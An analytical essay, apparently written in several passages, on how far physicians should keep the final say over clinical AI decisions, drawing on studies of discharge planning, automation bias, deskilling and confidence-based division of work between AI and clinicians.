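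Going home on Friday adds 4 percentage points to the first risk and 5 to the second. For the first couple, the added risk is equivalent to $0.04 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 30 = 2.3$ nights on the ward, less than the three they gain, so he should go home on Friday. For the second couple, it is equivalent to $0.04 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 100 = 5.8$ nights, so he should stay until Monday. Staying becomes the better plan once a couple think an injury is worse than 44 nights on the ward, and the forecast doesn't show whether they do.

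The couples' values are private information, like a surgeon's knowledge of adhesions, and the AI could do this sum itself if someone gave it the numbers. The example therefore shows only that somebody has to supply the values, not that a physician has to decide. But values are harder to pass on than knowledge of adhesions, because people don't know in advance how many nights at home are worth a given risk to a wife's back. Bundorf and Polyakova point out that patients often have no well-formed preferences about treatment outcomes, and that clinicians help to form them. The second man, for example, may find out how much he minds the risk only when a nurse asks who will lift him.

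Bundorf and Polyakova also doubt the usual ways of getting preferences into software. A program can recommend whatever satisfied similar people, but this assumes that those people chose well, and people who choose well have little need for advice. It can also copy an expert's advice, but this imposes the expert's values on everyone and would send both men home on the same day. They conclude that AI will complement many physicians as long as it remains poor at predicting what patients want. Their comment dates from a 2022 conference, and a language model can now ask the couple the same questions as the nurse, so AI seems less likely to remain poor at this than it did then.

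Asking the patient better questions would not settle how much other people's interests should count. Suppose a third man thinks a back injury to his wife would be only as bad as 10 nights on the ward. By his values he should go home on Friday, but his wife is the one who risks the injury. Another patient may also be waiting in the emergency department for his bed. Somebody has to weigh these people's interests against his, and he is not impartial.

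An AI that could literally see the future would settle more of these cases than one might expect. If both couples knew that the wife would hurt herself on Saturday night, both would probably choose Monday, and if they knew that nothing would go wrong, both would choose Friday. The couples disagree mostly about which risks to take, so the decision depends on values largely because even the best possible forecast leaves some uncertainty.

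### Parsons and Rodman's argument

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School make a broader case for physicians in a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarized in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases and health records. But managing a patient's care, they argue, means choosing which risks that patient should accept, and this choice has no single correct answer. Trials and guidelines reflect the populations studied, while patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that the trial did not measure. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and someone must be accountable for that decision.

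A physician may deviate from a guideline because the treatment's effect is uncertain or because the patient has different priorities. If a patient has three illnesses that would have kept her out of every trial, nobody knows how well the treatment will work for her. A perfect forecast would remove this reason for deviating. But if she would rather be alert at her granddaughter's wedding than live two months longer, the guideline can be wrong for her however accurate the forecast is.

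Parsons and Rodman conclude that the clinician's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision. They add that this ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A physician who signs whatever the AI proposes doesn't meet this condition, so Parsons and Rodman's argument doesn't support a final say that is only a formality.

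They also claim that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again considers how to preserve the relationship if things go badly. Both claims are plausible, but the resulting decision isn't always better. A physician who worries that a return to hospital would hurt her reputation might keep the first man in until Monday against his and his wife's wishes. The couple have different things at stake, namely three nights at home and the wife's back.

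### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody can be responsible for the decisions of a machine that learns, not even its makers or users. On his account, a person is responsible if she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or if she is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Either way, she must have had control, which means she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.

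Ordinary machines fit this account well. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it knows what to expect and accepts responsibility. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias then imagines an office lift that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The building's owner did nothing wrong either. Nobody had enough control to be responsible, and Matthias calls the growing class of such cases the responsibility gap.

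Hospital forecasting models fit this picture only partly. A model that engineers train only once does not change during use. But if it is a neural network, nobody can read its numerical weights as a list of rules, so even its builders cannot foresee every error.

A human expert could close the responsibility gap by checking each output and taking responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this "trivial solution" in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsies, because the program is meant for places that have no expert, and because nobody would need the machine if every machine came with one. This objection doesn't apply to a hospital, which has plenty of physicians and may want the AI because it forecasts better than they do. However, Matthias also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they have, and this is a problem in hospitals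 too. A physician who sees a 10% risk of intensive care can't check that number against the thousands of records behind it.

A physician can control what to do about a 10% risk. If she has time to think and the authority to hold a bed, she knows the relevant facts and has real alternatives, so she is responsible if she releases it. She isn't responsible for the 10% estimate itself. If it came from a data error that no reasonable physician would have noticed, blaming her for it would be what Matthias calls an injustice, since she had too little control over it. Giving physicians the final say therefore makes someone responsible for the plan, but only appears to make someone responsible for the forecast.

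A perfect forecast would close the part of the responsibility gap that the physician can't fill, since there would be no errors to answer for. Someone would still have chosen to accept a 10% risk on the patient's behalf, but that could be the physician at the bedside or a committee that decided in March to release every bed with a forecast risk below 10%. The committee's members knew the facts and had alternatives, so they meet Matthias's conditions for responsibility as well as the physician does. Matthias might disagree, because he argues that statistics about how often a machine performs well neither guarantee against errors nor help assign responsibility. This dismissal seems too quick, because a health authority that approves a vaccine with a rare serious side effect is responsible for accepting that risk, even though it could not know which patient would suffer from it.

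Perhaps no one is to blame for errors that nobody could have caught. Matthias notes that societies already treat some accidents this way and share the cost through taxes and insurance. An injured patient can receive compensation without anyone pretending that a physician was at fault.

### Reasons, objections and a change of course

If a ward sends a patient home too early, he has a complaint about the plan. He may also have a complaint about how the staff treated him, if nobody told him why he was leaving and nobody listened when he mentioned his wife. That second complaint could be fair even if the discharge date was right. A patient should be able to question a plan that determines where he sleeps and who lifts him.

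An explanation of the forecast doesn't answer his question. It might show that his oxygen level shortened his predicted stay by a day, but he wants to know why the staff think going home early is worth the risk to his wife. If a physician tells him that another weekend on the ward would weaken his legs, he can reply that his wife's back worries him more. This claim therefore holds even if the forecast is perfect, but in a narrower form, because he could still win an argument about what matters, though not one about the facts.

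An AI could meet some of it. A language model can give reasons, respond to an objection and propose a new date, and it can spend longer with him than a physician on a ward round. But the reasons it gives may not be what produced the plan, particularly if a separate program made the forecast, though physicians rationalize too. Being heard is also worth little unless the listener can change the plan. A chatbot that cannot move the date is no better for him than a clerk who cannot move it or a physician who can only tell him that the system has scheduled him for Friday.

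Even a physician who is allowed to change the plan can find it hard to do so. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's output could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient, justifying the lack of a biopsy and risking a delayed cancer diagnosis. If a hospital asks physicians for reasons only when they disagree with the AI, agreeing becomes easier, to the detriment of patients whose plans need changing. Asking for one line of reasons with every discharge plan would remove that difference.

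The patient's claim doesn't require a physician to decide every case. A hospital could let the AI propose each discharge date and offer anyone who objects a prompt conversation with a person who can change it. With 20,000 discharges a year, if 5% of patients objected and each conversation took 15 minutes, the conversations would take 250 hours. Having a physician spend three minutes on every discharge would take 1,000 hours. But the patients with the best objections may be too ill or too polite to raise them, so staff would have to ask each patient whether anyone at home will struggle.

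### What patients want

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want a human involved. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions, provided that a clinician could review and override them. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that clinicians underestimate this comfort. In primary care, 36% of them think their patients would be at ease with decisions driven by AI, about 20 percentage points below the share of patients who say they are.

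The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pasquini, 2026, *Methodology*). For each of eight healthcare tasks, people could say they were open to AI doing it on its own, open to it with a human doing the final review, or opposed to AI having any part. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that solid majorities were open to AI scheduling and translating, though more of them wanted a human final review than wanted AI to work alone (52% to 26% for translation). Only 5% were open to AI deciding insurance claims on its own, and 46% opposed it having any part in them.

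Pew also found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Gallup's result may be more favourable because it mentioned the clinician's power to override, which would suggest that people care a great deal about this power, but the two surveys also differed in other ways. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a third survey, led by Stanford, in which 88.4% thought a healthcare provider would be better than a chatbot at helping them understand their care plan. Nearly a third were neutral about their provider using AI. People who had already used AI for their health trusted it more, though they may have used it because they trusted it. Opinion could well shift as more people try it.

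None of these pollsters reports asking whether people would still want a human to decide if the human made their care worse. The surveys therefore don't show how many people want a physician to review the AI because they expect the physician to catch mistakes, and how many would want a human even if accuracy suffered. The first group holds a belief that evidence could show to be false, while the second expresses a value that should count for a lot in their own care. A majority's preference for a human also doesn't give the majority the right to decide for a patient who would rather have the AI's plan.

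The polls are a good reason to tell patients about AI and offer them more choice. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of respondents think it extremely or very important for providers to tell them when they use AI. The Pew Research Center found that 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and that 63% would like more. Respondents wanted more say for themselves, and leaving the final decision to a physician doesn't necessarily give them that.

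### The case against physicians' authority

Opponents of giving physicians the final say point to the harm it could do to patients. Suppose a hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, and physicians' changes to the AI's plans raise the share who suffer serious harm from 4% to 4.5%. Anyone who defends the physicians' authority on ethical grounds has to explain to the 100 additional people harmed each year why it was worth it. It is plausible that physicians would make the plans worse, since people who work with AI often do worse than the AI alone. Advisory Board (2026) summarizes an argument that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at tasks from taking a history to managing chronic disease, and that pairing the two is a mistake. In one study it mentions, the language model o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in about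 16% of 302. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) raises the same concern in its title.

Part of the reply is that these comparisons use measures that count a good deviation as a mistake. A diagnosis is right or wrong, and Parsons and Rodman already concede the comparison on diagnosis. But the comparisons also test whether prescribed treatment follows guidelines, and a physician who departs from a guideline because her patient has other goals would lose points.

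The discharge example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an AI that uses average values would keep 100 men like the first one until Monday, and their physicians send them home on Friday instead. On average, four more of the men return to hospital and five more wives injure themselves, so the physicians' decisions would look worse in a study that counts harms. But the couples gain 300 nights at home, and by their own values the added harms are equivalent to losing 230.

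The argument from patients' values supports only the changes that physicians make because of those values. A physician who keeps a patient in the hospital because she thinks the AI has underestimated his risk is making a forecast, and if such changes tend to be wrong, they have no ethical justification. Hospitals could distinguish the two kinds of change by recording why a physician changed each plan. Without such records, physicians' forecasting errors can be defended as respect for patients' values.

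The second objection is that people can write values into a system, and that this may be fairer. A hospital can publish how it weighs a night at home against a risk of injury, let patients' groups criticize the numbers, and apply them to everyone. Patients can't see how a physician weighs these things, and two patients who want the same thing may get different plans because different physicians were on duty. The objection seems right where patients' values hardly differ, but the two couples' values differ so much that a single set of numbers gives one couple the wrong plan. The hospital could let patients change the numbers, but the second man would then need someone to help him work out his own. No list will include everything that matters either, such as a patient's refusal to leave his dog with the neighbours again.

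The third objection is that the patient has a better claim than the physician to decide on values, because he lives with the result. UVA Research News ends with a similar point, that the patient, not the computer, has to live with the consequences, but this reasoning also counts against the physician. She may think that everyone is better off at home, or that no risk to a wife is worth taking, but her training gives her no special authority on either point.

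Defenders of physicians can accept most of this. A delirious patient can't decide, and someone has to speak for the patient's wife and for the person waiting for the bed. A physician may also refuse to give treatment she thinks will only do harm. But when a competent patient chooses between reasonable options, her job is to explain them, help him work out what he wants and then carry out his choice. Bundorf and Polyakova expect physicians to do more of this as AI gets better at prediction. This role is valuable, and it is closer to advising than to having the final say.

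### From reserved minutes to discharge dates

These arguments have little force when a hospital decides how long to reserve for a routine operation. Choosing 137 minutes over 120 involves a trade-off, but the hospital can settle it once by deciding how much weight to give idle time and overtime. The people who set those weights are morally responsible for them. A nurse who has to collect her son at six is more likely than the patient to have a view about the extra 17 minutes, so she has a better claim to hear the reasons for the hospital's choice and to object. None of this gives the surgeon a reason to approve each reservation.

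The right date for an operation depends partly on the patient's life outside the hospital. A man who cares for his wife may have arranged for their daughter to stay with them on Tuesday. If the AI moves his hernia repair to Thursday, he should be able to reach someone who can move it back. A scheduler can do that, and the hospital needs to involve a physician only if the delay could affect his health or he wants to know whether it could.

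All three arguments apply to discharge and treatment decisions, though mostly when the options are about equally good or the patient's circumstances are unusual. For example, a healthy 30-year-old woman who wants to go home the day after a routine operation probably doesn't need anyone to weigh her values.

A scheduling decision can sometimes become an ethical one during the day. Suppose the morning's operations overrun, and at four in the afternoon the hospital must either cancel the last one or keep four staff for two more hours. The patient has fasted since midnight, and her tumour is growing slowly. A forecast can show how late the operation would end and how much a week's delay would add to her risk, but someone still has to decide whether the staff stay. If the hospital cancels, a person who took part in the decision should tell her why in person, and be able to reverse it if she gives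 a reason nobody had considered.

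## How often physicians catch a wrong AI output

The authority to reverse a plan doesn't help a patient if nobody notices that the plan is wrong. Suppose the AI misreads a procedure code and forecasts 60 minutes for an operation that will take three hours. To catch the error and act on it, the surgeon needs evidence besides the forecast, time to compare the two, enough skill to see that 60 minutes is implausible, and the freedom to reject the forecast. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, likewise describes a human in the loop as insufficient when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, have too little time or face too many outputs.

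Small weaknesses at each step add up. Suppose 100 forecasts are badly wrong. The surgeon has time to look properly at 70 of them and has separate evidence about 60% of those, which leaves 42. She recognizes the problem in 80% of the 42 and changes the plan in 90% of those cases, so she corrects about 30 of the original 100.

### An AI that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomized study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether physicians notice when an AI stops working. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block of cases, they also mismatched the audio and visual cues. The physicians' accuracy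 fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 6 of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

The AI in the last block had 0% reliability, so physicians could answer correctly only by overriding it. They did not follow it blindly, since they rejected its answer in at least 58% of cases, but they may have accepted it in as many as 42%.

At the start, the physicians relied on the AI too little. They scored 81%, but could have scored 90% by copying it every time. One fixed habit could explain both this score and the one in the last block. A physician who copies the AI in about a quarter of cases, and is right 78% of the time in the rest, would score 81% with the good AI and 58% with the one that is always wrong. That would be a form of naive advice weighting. But the mismatched cues may also have made the physicians' own judgment worse in the last block,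 and two scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The researchers asked one group to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. This did not improve performance, even though it gave the physicians something to compare with the output. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The study included only 48 physicians, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

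The study tested a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The researchers call their findings initial evidence. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice. This makes the study less realistic, but it is little reason for reassurance, because a sudden failure should be easier to notice than a slow decline.

### Advice with planted errors

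Most AI in use is right most of the time, so the usual danger is a wrong answer among many right ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

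Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because the flawed group received bad advice in only three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed group's leading diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the cases with errors.

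The trial's comparison group received good advice, so the trial doesn't show that bad advice is worse than none. Even physicians who ignored a planted error missed out on help that the others received. Older experiments compare bad advice with no advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites one in which physicians reading electrocardiograms with occasionally incorrect advice were far less accurate than they were unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations also made people less accurate than they were without AI. This harm is automation bias in the strict sense, since the physicians would have done better alone.

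Experience only partly protects physicians from wrong AI outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

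| Radiologist's experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Some of those mammograms may have been hard to grade even without a suggestion, so the table doesn't measure automation bias alone.

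Warnings about individual outputs seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light that the researchers derived from three language models of other families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

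The traffic light gave physicians some evidence about each answer from a source other than the AI that produced it. But the researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Models trained on similar text probably share more of their natural mistakes. And if a patient's adhesions are missing from the record, all four models lack that information, and the light may well be green for a wrong answer.

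### Evidence the AI did not use

A surgeon who knows about a patient's adhesions can see without a traffic-light signal that the AI's forecast is too short, because the AI didn't use that fact. Private information therefore helps physicians detect errors as well as improve forecasts.

Suppose an AI and a physician each predict whether 100 patients will need intensive care, and each is right on 80 of them. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's, she will disagree with it on 16 of the 20 patients it gets wrong. If she instead reads the same data as the AI and makes the same mistake on 15 of those 20, she is still right on 80 patients overall, but she disagrees with only 5 of the AI's errors and has no reason to question the other 15.

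When she and the AI disagree, she is wrong half the time, so she can't tell from the disagreement alone who made the mistake. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree about 32 patients and she is wrong about 16. If they share most of their errors, they disagree about 10 and she is wrong about 5. This may be partly why forming a view first didn't help physicians with the heart sounds. It gave them a second answer but no further evidence for choosing between the two.

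Information that only the physician has can provide evidence that an AI output is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. A physician can't recompute a discharge forecast based on a thousand variables, but if a nursing home has called to say it has no places, she can easily check the forecast against that.

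The idea that private information helps physicians catch errors is an inference from how errors overlap. These trials varied the quality or presentation of the advice, not whether physicians had facts that the AI lacked. The Stanford X-ray experiment gives some reason to doubt the idea, since its radiologists combined the AI's output badly with what they knew. Private information also helps a physician catch only errors related to it. A surgeon who knows about the adhesions may still overlook that the AI has the wrong age for the patient.

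In hospitals that pass physicians' knowledge to the AI, surgeons may start to read its summaries of old operation reports instead of the reports themselves. A mistake in a summary would then skew the forecast and also mislead the surgeon. Surgeons can act as a check only if they sometimes go back to the report or the patient.

### Losing the skill to check

Regular use of AI may also make physicians worse at the task they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept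 doing some colonoscopies without it.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had 27.6 years of experience.

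However, the later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences between the groups could explain part of it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were about equally common in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy.

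A lapse of attention is the more plausible explanation, because three months seems too short for a doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like after 27 years of practice. Scientific American quotes the researchers' suggestion that continuous exposure to AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. Zhou cites a separate experiment in which people moved their eyes less across the colonoscopy video when an AI was marking polyps. A doctor who has stopped searching the whole screen will miss the polyps that the AI misses, even those she would recognize at once if she looked at them.

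This doesn't mean the AI harmed patients overall. Zhou also cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. A clinic that always has the AI on may find more adenomas even if its doctors lose some skill. But doctors keep the final say to protect patients when the AI fails, which is when the loss of skill would matter.

Evidence of skill loss beyond colonoscopy is thin. The Association of American Medical Colleges finds little empirical support so far for a widespread decline, although nearly 75% of clinicians in a recent industry survey worried about it. Surgeons who accept duration forecasts for years might lose their sense of how long operations take, but the colonoscopy study doesn't show whether they would. Such a surgeon would still know about the adhesions but might no longer be able to judge whether they add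 20 minutes or 45.

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to perform a task without AI before they use a tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This rule should help trainees who would otherwise never learn the task, but it would have done little for the doctors in Poland, who could all perform the task before they started using AI.

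Keeping a skill probably takes regular practice. A surgeon could estimate the length of one operation in ten before seeing the forecast, then compare both numbers with the actual time. This would take her a few minutes a week, and the hospital could see whether her estimates were getting worse. It is not known whether this would work. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the colonoscopy study, told *Scientific American* that there is no established solution to loss of skill.

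### After the AI goes live

An AI can also get worse without anyone changing it, because patients and hospital routines change. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all of the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI afterwards. Some hospitals may have had one without reporting it, but the omission is still striking because human oversight is the standard answer to safety questions in this area.

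Research on people working with AI has a similar gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 121 (86%) reported positive findings, such as better performance, faster work or greater acceptance by users. The reviewers warn against treating that percentage as a measure of effectiveness, because the outcomes varied widely and few studies followed what happened to patients. Most of the studies concerned diagnosis, and only 11 dealt with administrative work and documentation, the category closest to scheduling.

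Few of these studies can show whether physicians rely on AI at the right times. Of the 140 studies, 57 explicitly measured trust, but most of those only asked people how much they trusted the system. Only six measured calibration, for example whether people trusted the AI when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong. Ten described misplaced trust or distrust, including clinicians who accepted incorrect recommendations. Few studies mentioned loss of skill, and none tracked it systematically over time.

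Thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible, while only six proposed continuous monitoring for a decline in performance. A physician can then take the blame for errors she had little chance of seeing. Strong and colleagues recommend designs that encourage clinicians to reason independently before they see the AI's output. This is sensible advice for keeping a skill, but the heart-sound study suggests that hospitals shouldn't rely on it to catch errors.

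A gradual decline, like a rare flaw, is much easier for a hospital to notice than for one physician. Suppose the share of discharge forecasts that turn out right falls from 90% to 85%. Someone would have to check about 250 forecasts against what happened to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A physician who plans for 200 patients a year would need 15 months to check that many, if she kept count. A hospital with 20,000 discharges a year makes that many forecasts in five days. Neely reports that the heart-sound researchers also favour controls at the level of the organization, which can monitor patterns across thousands of decisions.

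Physicians' disagreements with the AI are useful data. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS trust in England studied cases in which clinicians and a fracture-detection AI disagreed, then used the results to develop a checklist for introducing other AI tools. A rising number of overrides could alert a hospital to a problem before any one physician notices a trend. A steady number is less informative, since physicians may be accepting more of the AI's errors. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, therefore calls for research on how to measure over-reliance and loss of skill alongside the usual measures of performance.

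Neely proposes a direct test, in which an organization plants known errors among the outputs people review and counts how many they catch. A hospital could show surgeons a few false durations, such as 60 minutes for a three-hour operation, and have the software remove these errors before the schedule takes effect. A precise estimate would require a fair number of errors. If a surgeon catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81%. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the range to between 50 and 70%. But few surgeons review enough forecasts for a hospital to plant 100 errors among them, so it would have to pool results across a department.

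## Leaving some decisions to the AI alone

Surgeons who must approve every duration forecast spend most of their review time on forecasts that need no change. In the earlier example, two-minute reviews of 20,000 forecasts took about 670 hours a year. If the AI settled 14,000 of them alone, surgeons could spend nearly seven minutes on each of the other 6,000 in the same total time. The hospital would have to decide in advance which operations need a surgeon's attention.

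Walzner, Poreschack and colleagues (2023), in *Division of Labor between Humans and Algorithms in Healthcare*, tried this with surgical durations, using data from a university hospital. To help cope with staff shortages, they wanted to reduce human effort without losing much accuracy. They found that the hospital could do this by assigning each prediction to the AI alone, a person alone, or the two together. Their result suggests that a person need not take part in every prediction, even if people and algorithms together do better than algorithms alone. But past data can't show how surgeons would behave under such a system. They might think harder about the operations they still reviewed, or lose their sense of how long routine ones take.

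### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in the 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a general method for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient will need an intensive-care bed. The AI has to give calibrated probabilities, which means that about 80% of the cases it rates at 80% turn out to be a yes. If its probability is $x$ and it picks the likelier answer, it is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The designer then measures $V(x)$, the share of cases people get right after seeing $x$ and adding whatever else they know. The AI should decide alone when

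$$V(x) < \max(x, 1-x)$$

People who combined the AI's probability perfectly with their own knowledge could never be less accurate than the AI alone, since at worst they could copy it. The accuracy argument for automation therefore depends on people using the AI's advice badly, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did.

The researchers tested the method on fact-checking, not medicine. They recruited 1,501 American adults online, and each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability for each statement and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. They could also search the web, which GPT-4o could not.

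When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, far better than the AI's coin toss. When it gave 81%, they were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by copying it. Automation was more accurate whenever the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%. A second experiment, with about 2,000 new participants, compared several ways of dividing the work:

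| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Requiring a person to decide every statement reduced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with the best division of statements between people and the AI, and took more than twice as long. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest made almost no difference, because those probabilities were close to 50% and gave them little information. Assistance matters more where a person must decide every case, as California requires before an insurer refuses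 care. When people decided every statement, their accuracy was 68.9% without the AI's probability and 72.3% with it.

A better AI leaves fewer decisions for people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the best division of work would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Sending those statements to people would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. Having people decide everything with the AI's help would lower it to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to a probability from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that in 12 of them, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous.

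Physicians may make different mistakes from online fact-checkers. The fact-checkers mostly trusted their own research too much, while the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Either mistake can make people less accurate than a confident AI, so the method could be useful in hospitals too. However, each hospital would have to measure $V(x)$ for its own staff and decisions.

It would also have to replace accuracy with a measure of harm. Suppose the AI puts a patient's chance of needing intensive care at 25%. Under the fact-checking thresholds, that counts as a confident no, so the AI would release the bed. But the hospital in the earlier example wants to hold a bed at any probability above 20%, so it should keep this one. The method allows for this change because the designer can measure the harm from people's decisions instead of how often they are right.

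### When the AI is confident because it lacks a fact

Sorting cases by the AI's confidence works less well when physicians know something the AI doesn't. Suppose 1,000 hernia repairs look the same to the AI, but 980 take about an hour and 20 take two and a half hours. Those 20 patients have adhesions from surgery at another hospital, which the surgeon knows about but which aren't in the record. If durations within each group typically vary by 10 minutes, the AI's best forecast for all 1,000 is 62 minutes, with a typical error of 16 minutes. That error is small compared with the 40 minutes in the earlier example, so a hospital that leaves the forecasts for its most predictable operations to the AI would do so for all 1,000, including the 20 long ones.

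The AI is right about how much operations of this kind vary, so it isn't overconfident here. Its forecast is good for 98% of them. But the other 20 operations overrun by 88 minutes each, 29 hours in total, and the AI's output doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

Because $V(x)$ is an average, surgeons who worsen many routine forecasts but correct a few important ones may look worse than the AI overall, and the hospital would then automate both kinds. Calibration can't prevent this, because it also concerns averages over cases with the same forecast. Automation beat the fact-checkers in the confident cases even though they could look up things GPT-4o didn't know, but misjudging a statement could not keep an operating team at work until nine in the evening, as a wrong surgical forecast can.

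Having surgeons review all 1,000 forecasts for two minutes each would take 33 hours. Asking on the booking form whether anything about the patient makes the operation unusual would take 10 seconds per patient, or less than three hours in total. If surgeons mention the adhesions in 15 of the 20 cases and the hospital reserves the right time for those, the hospital avoids 22 hours of overruns. The AI still decides how much time to reserve for every operation that nobody flags, and surgeons can take an operation out of the automatic process without having to approve the others.

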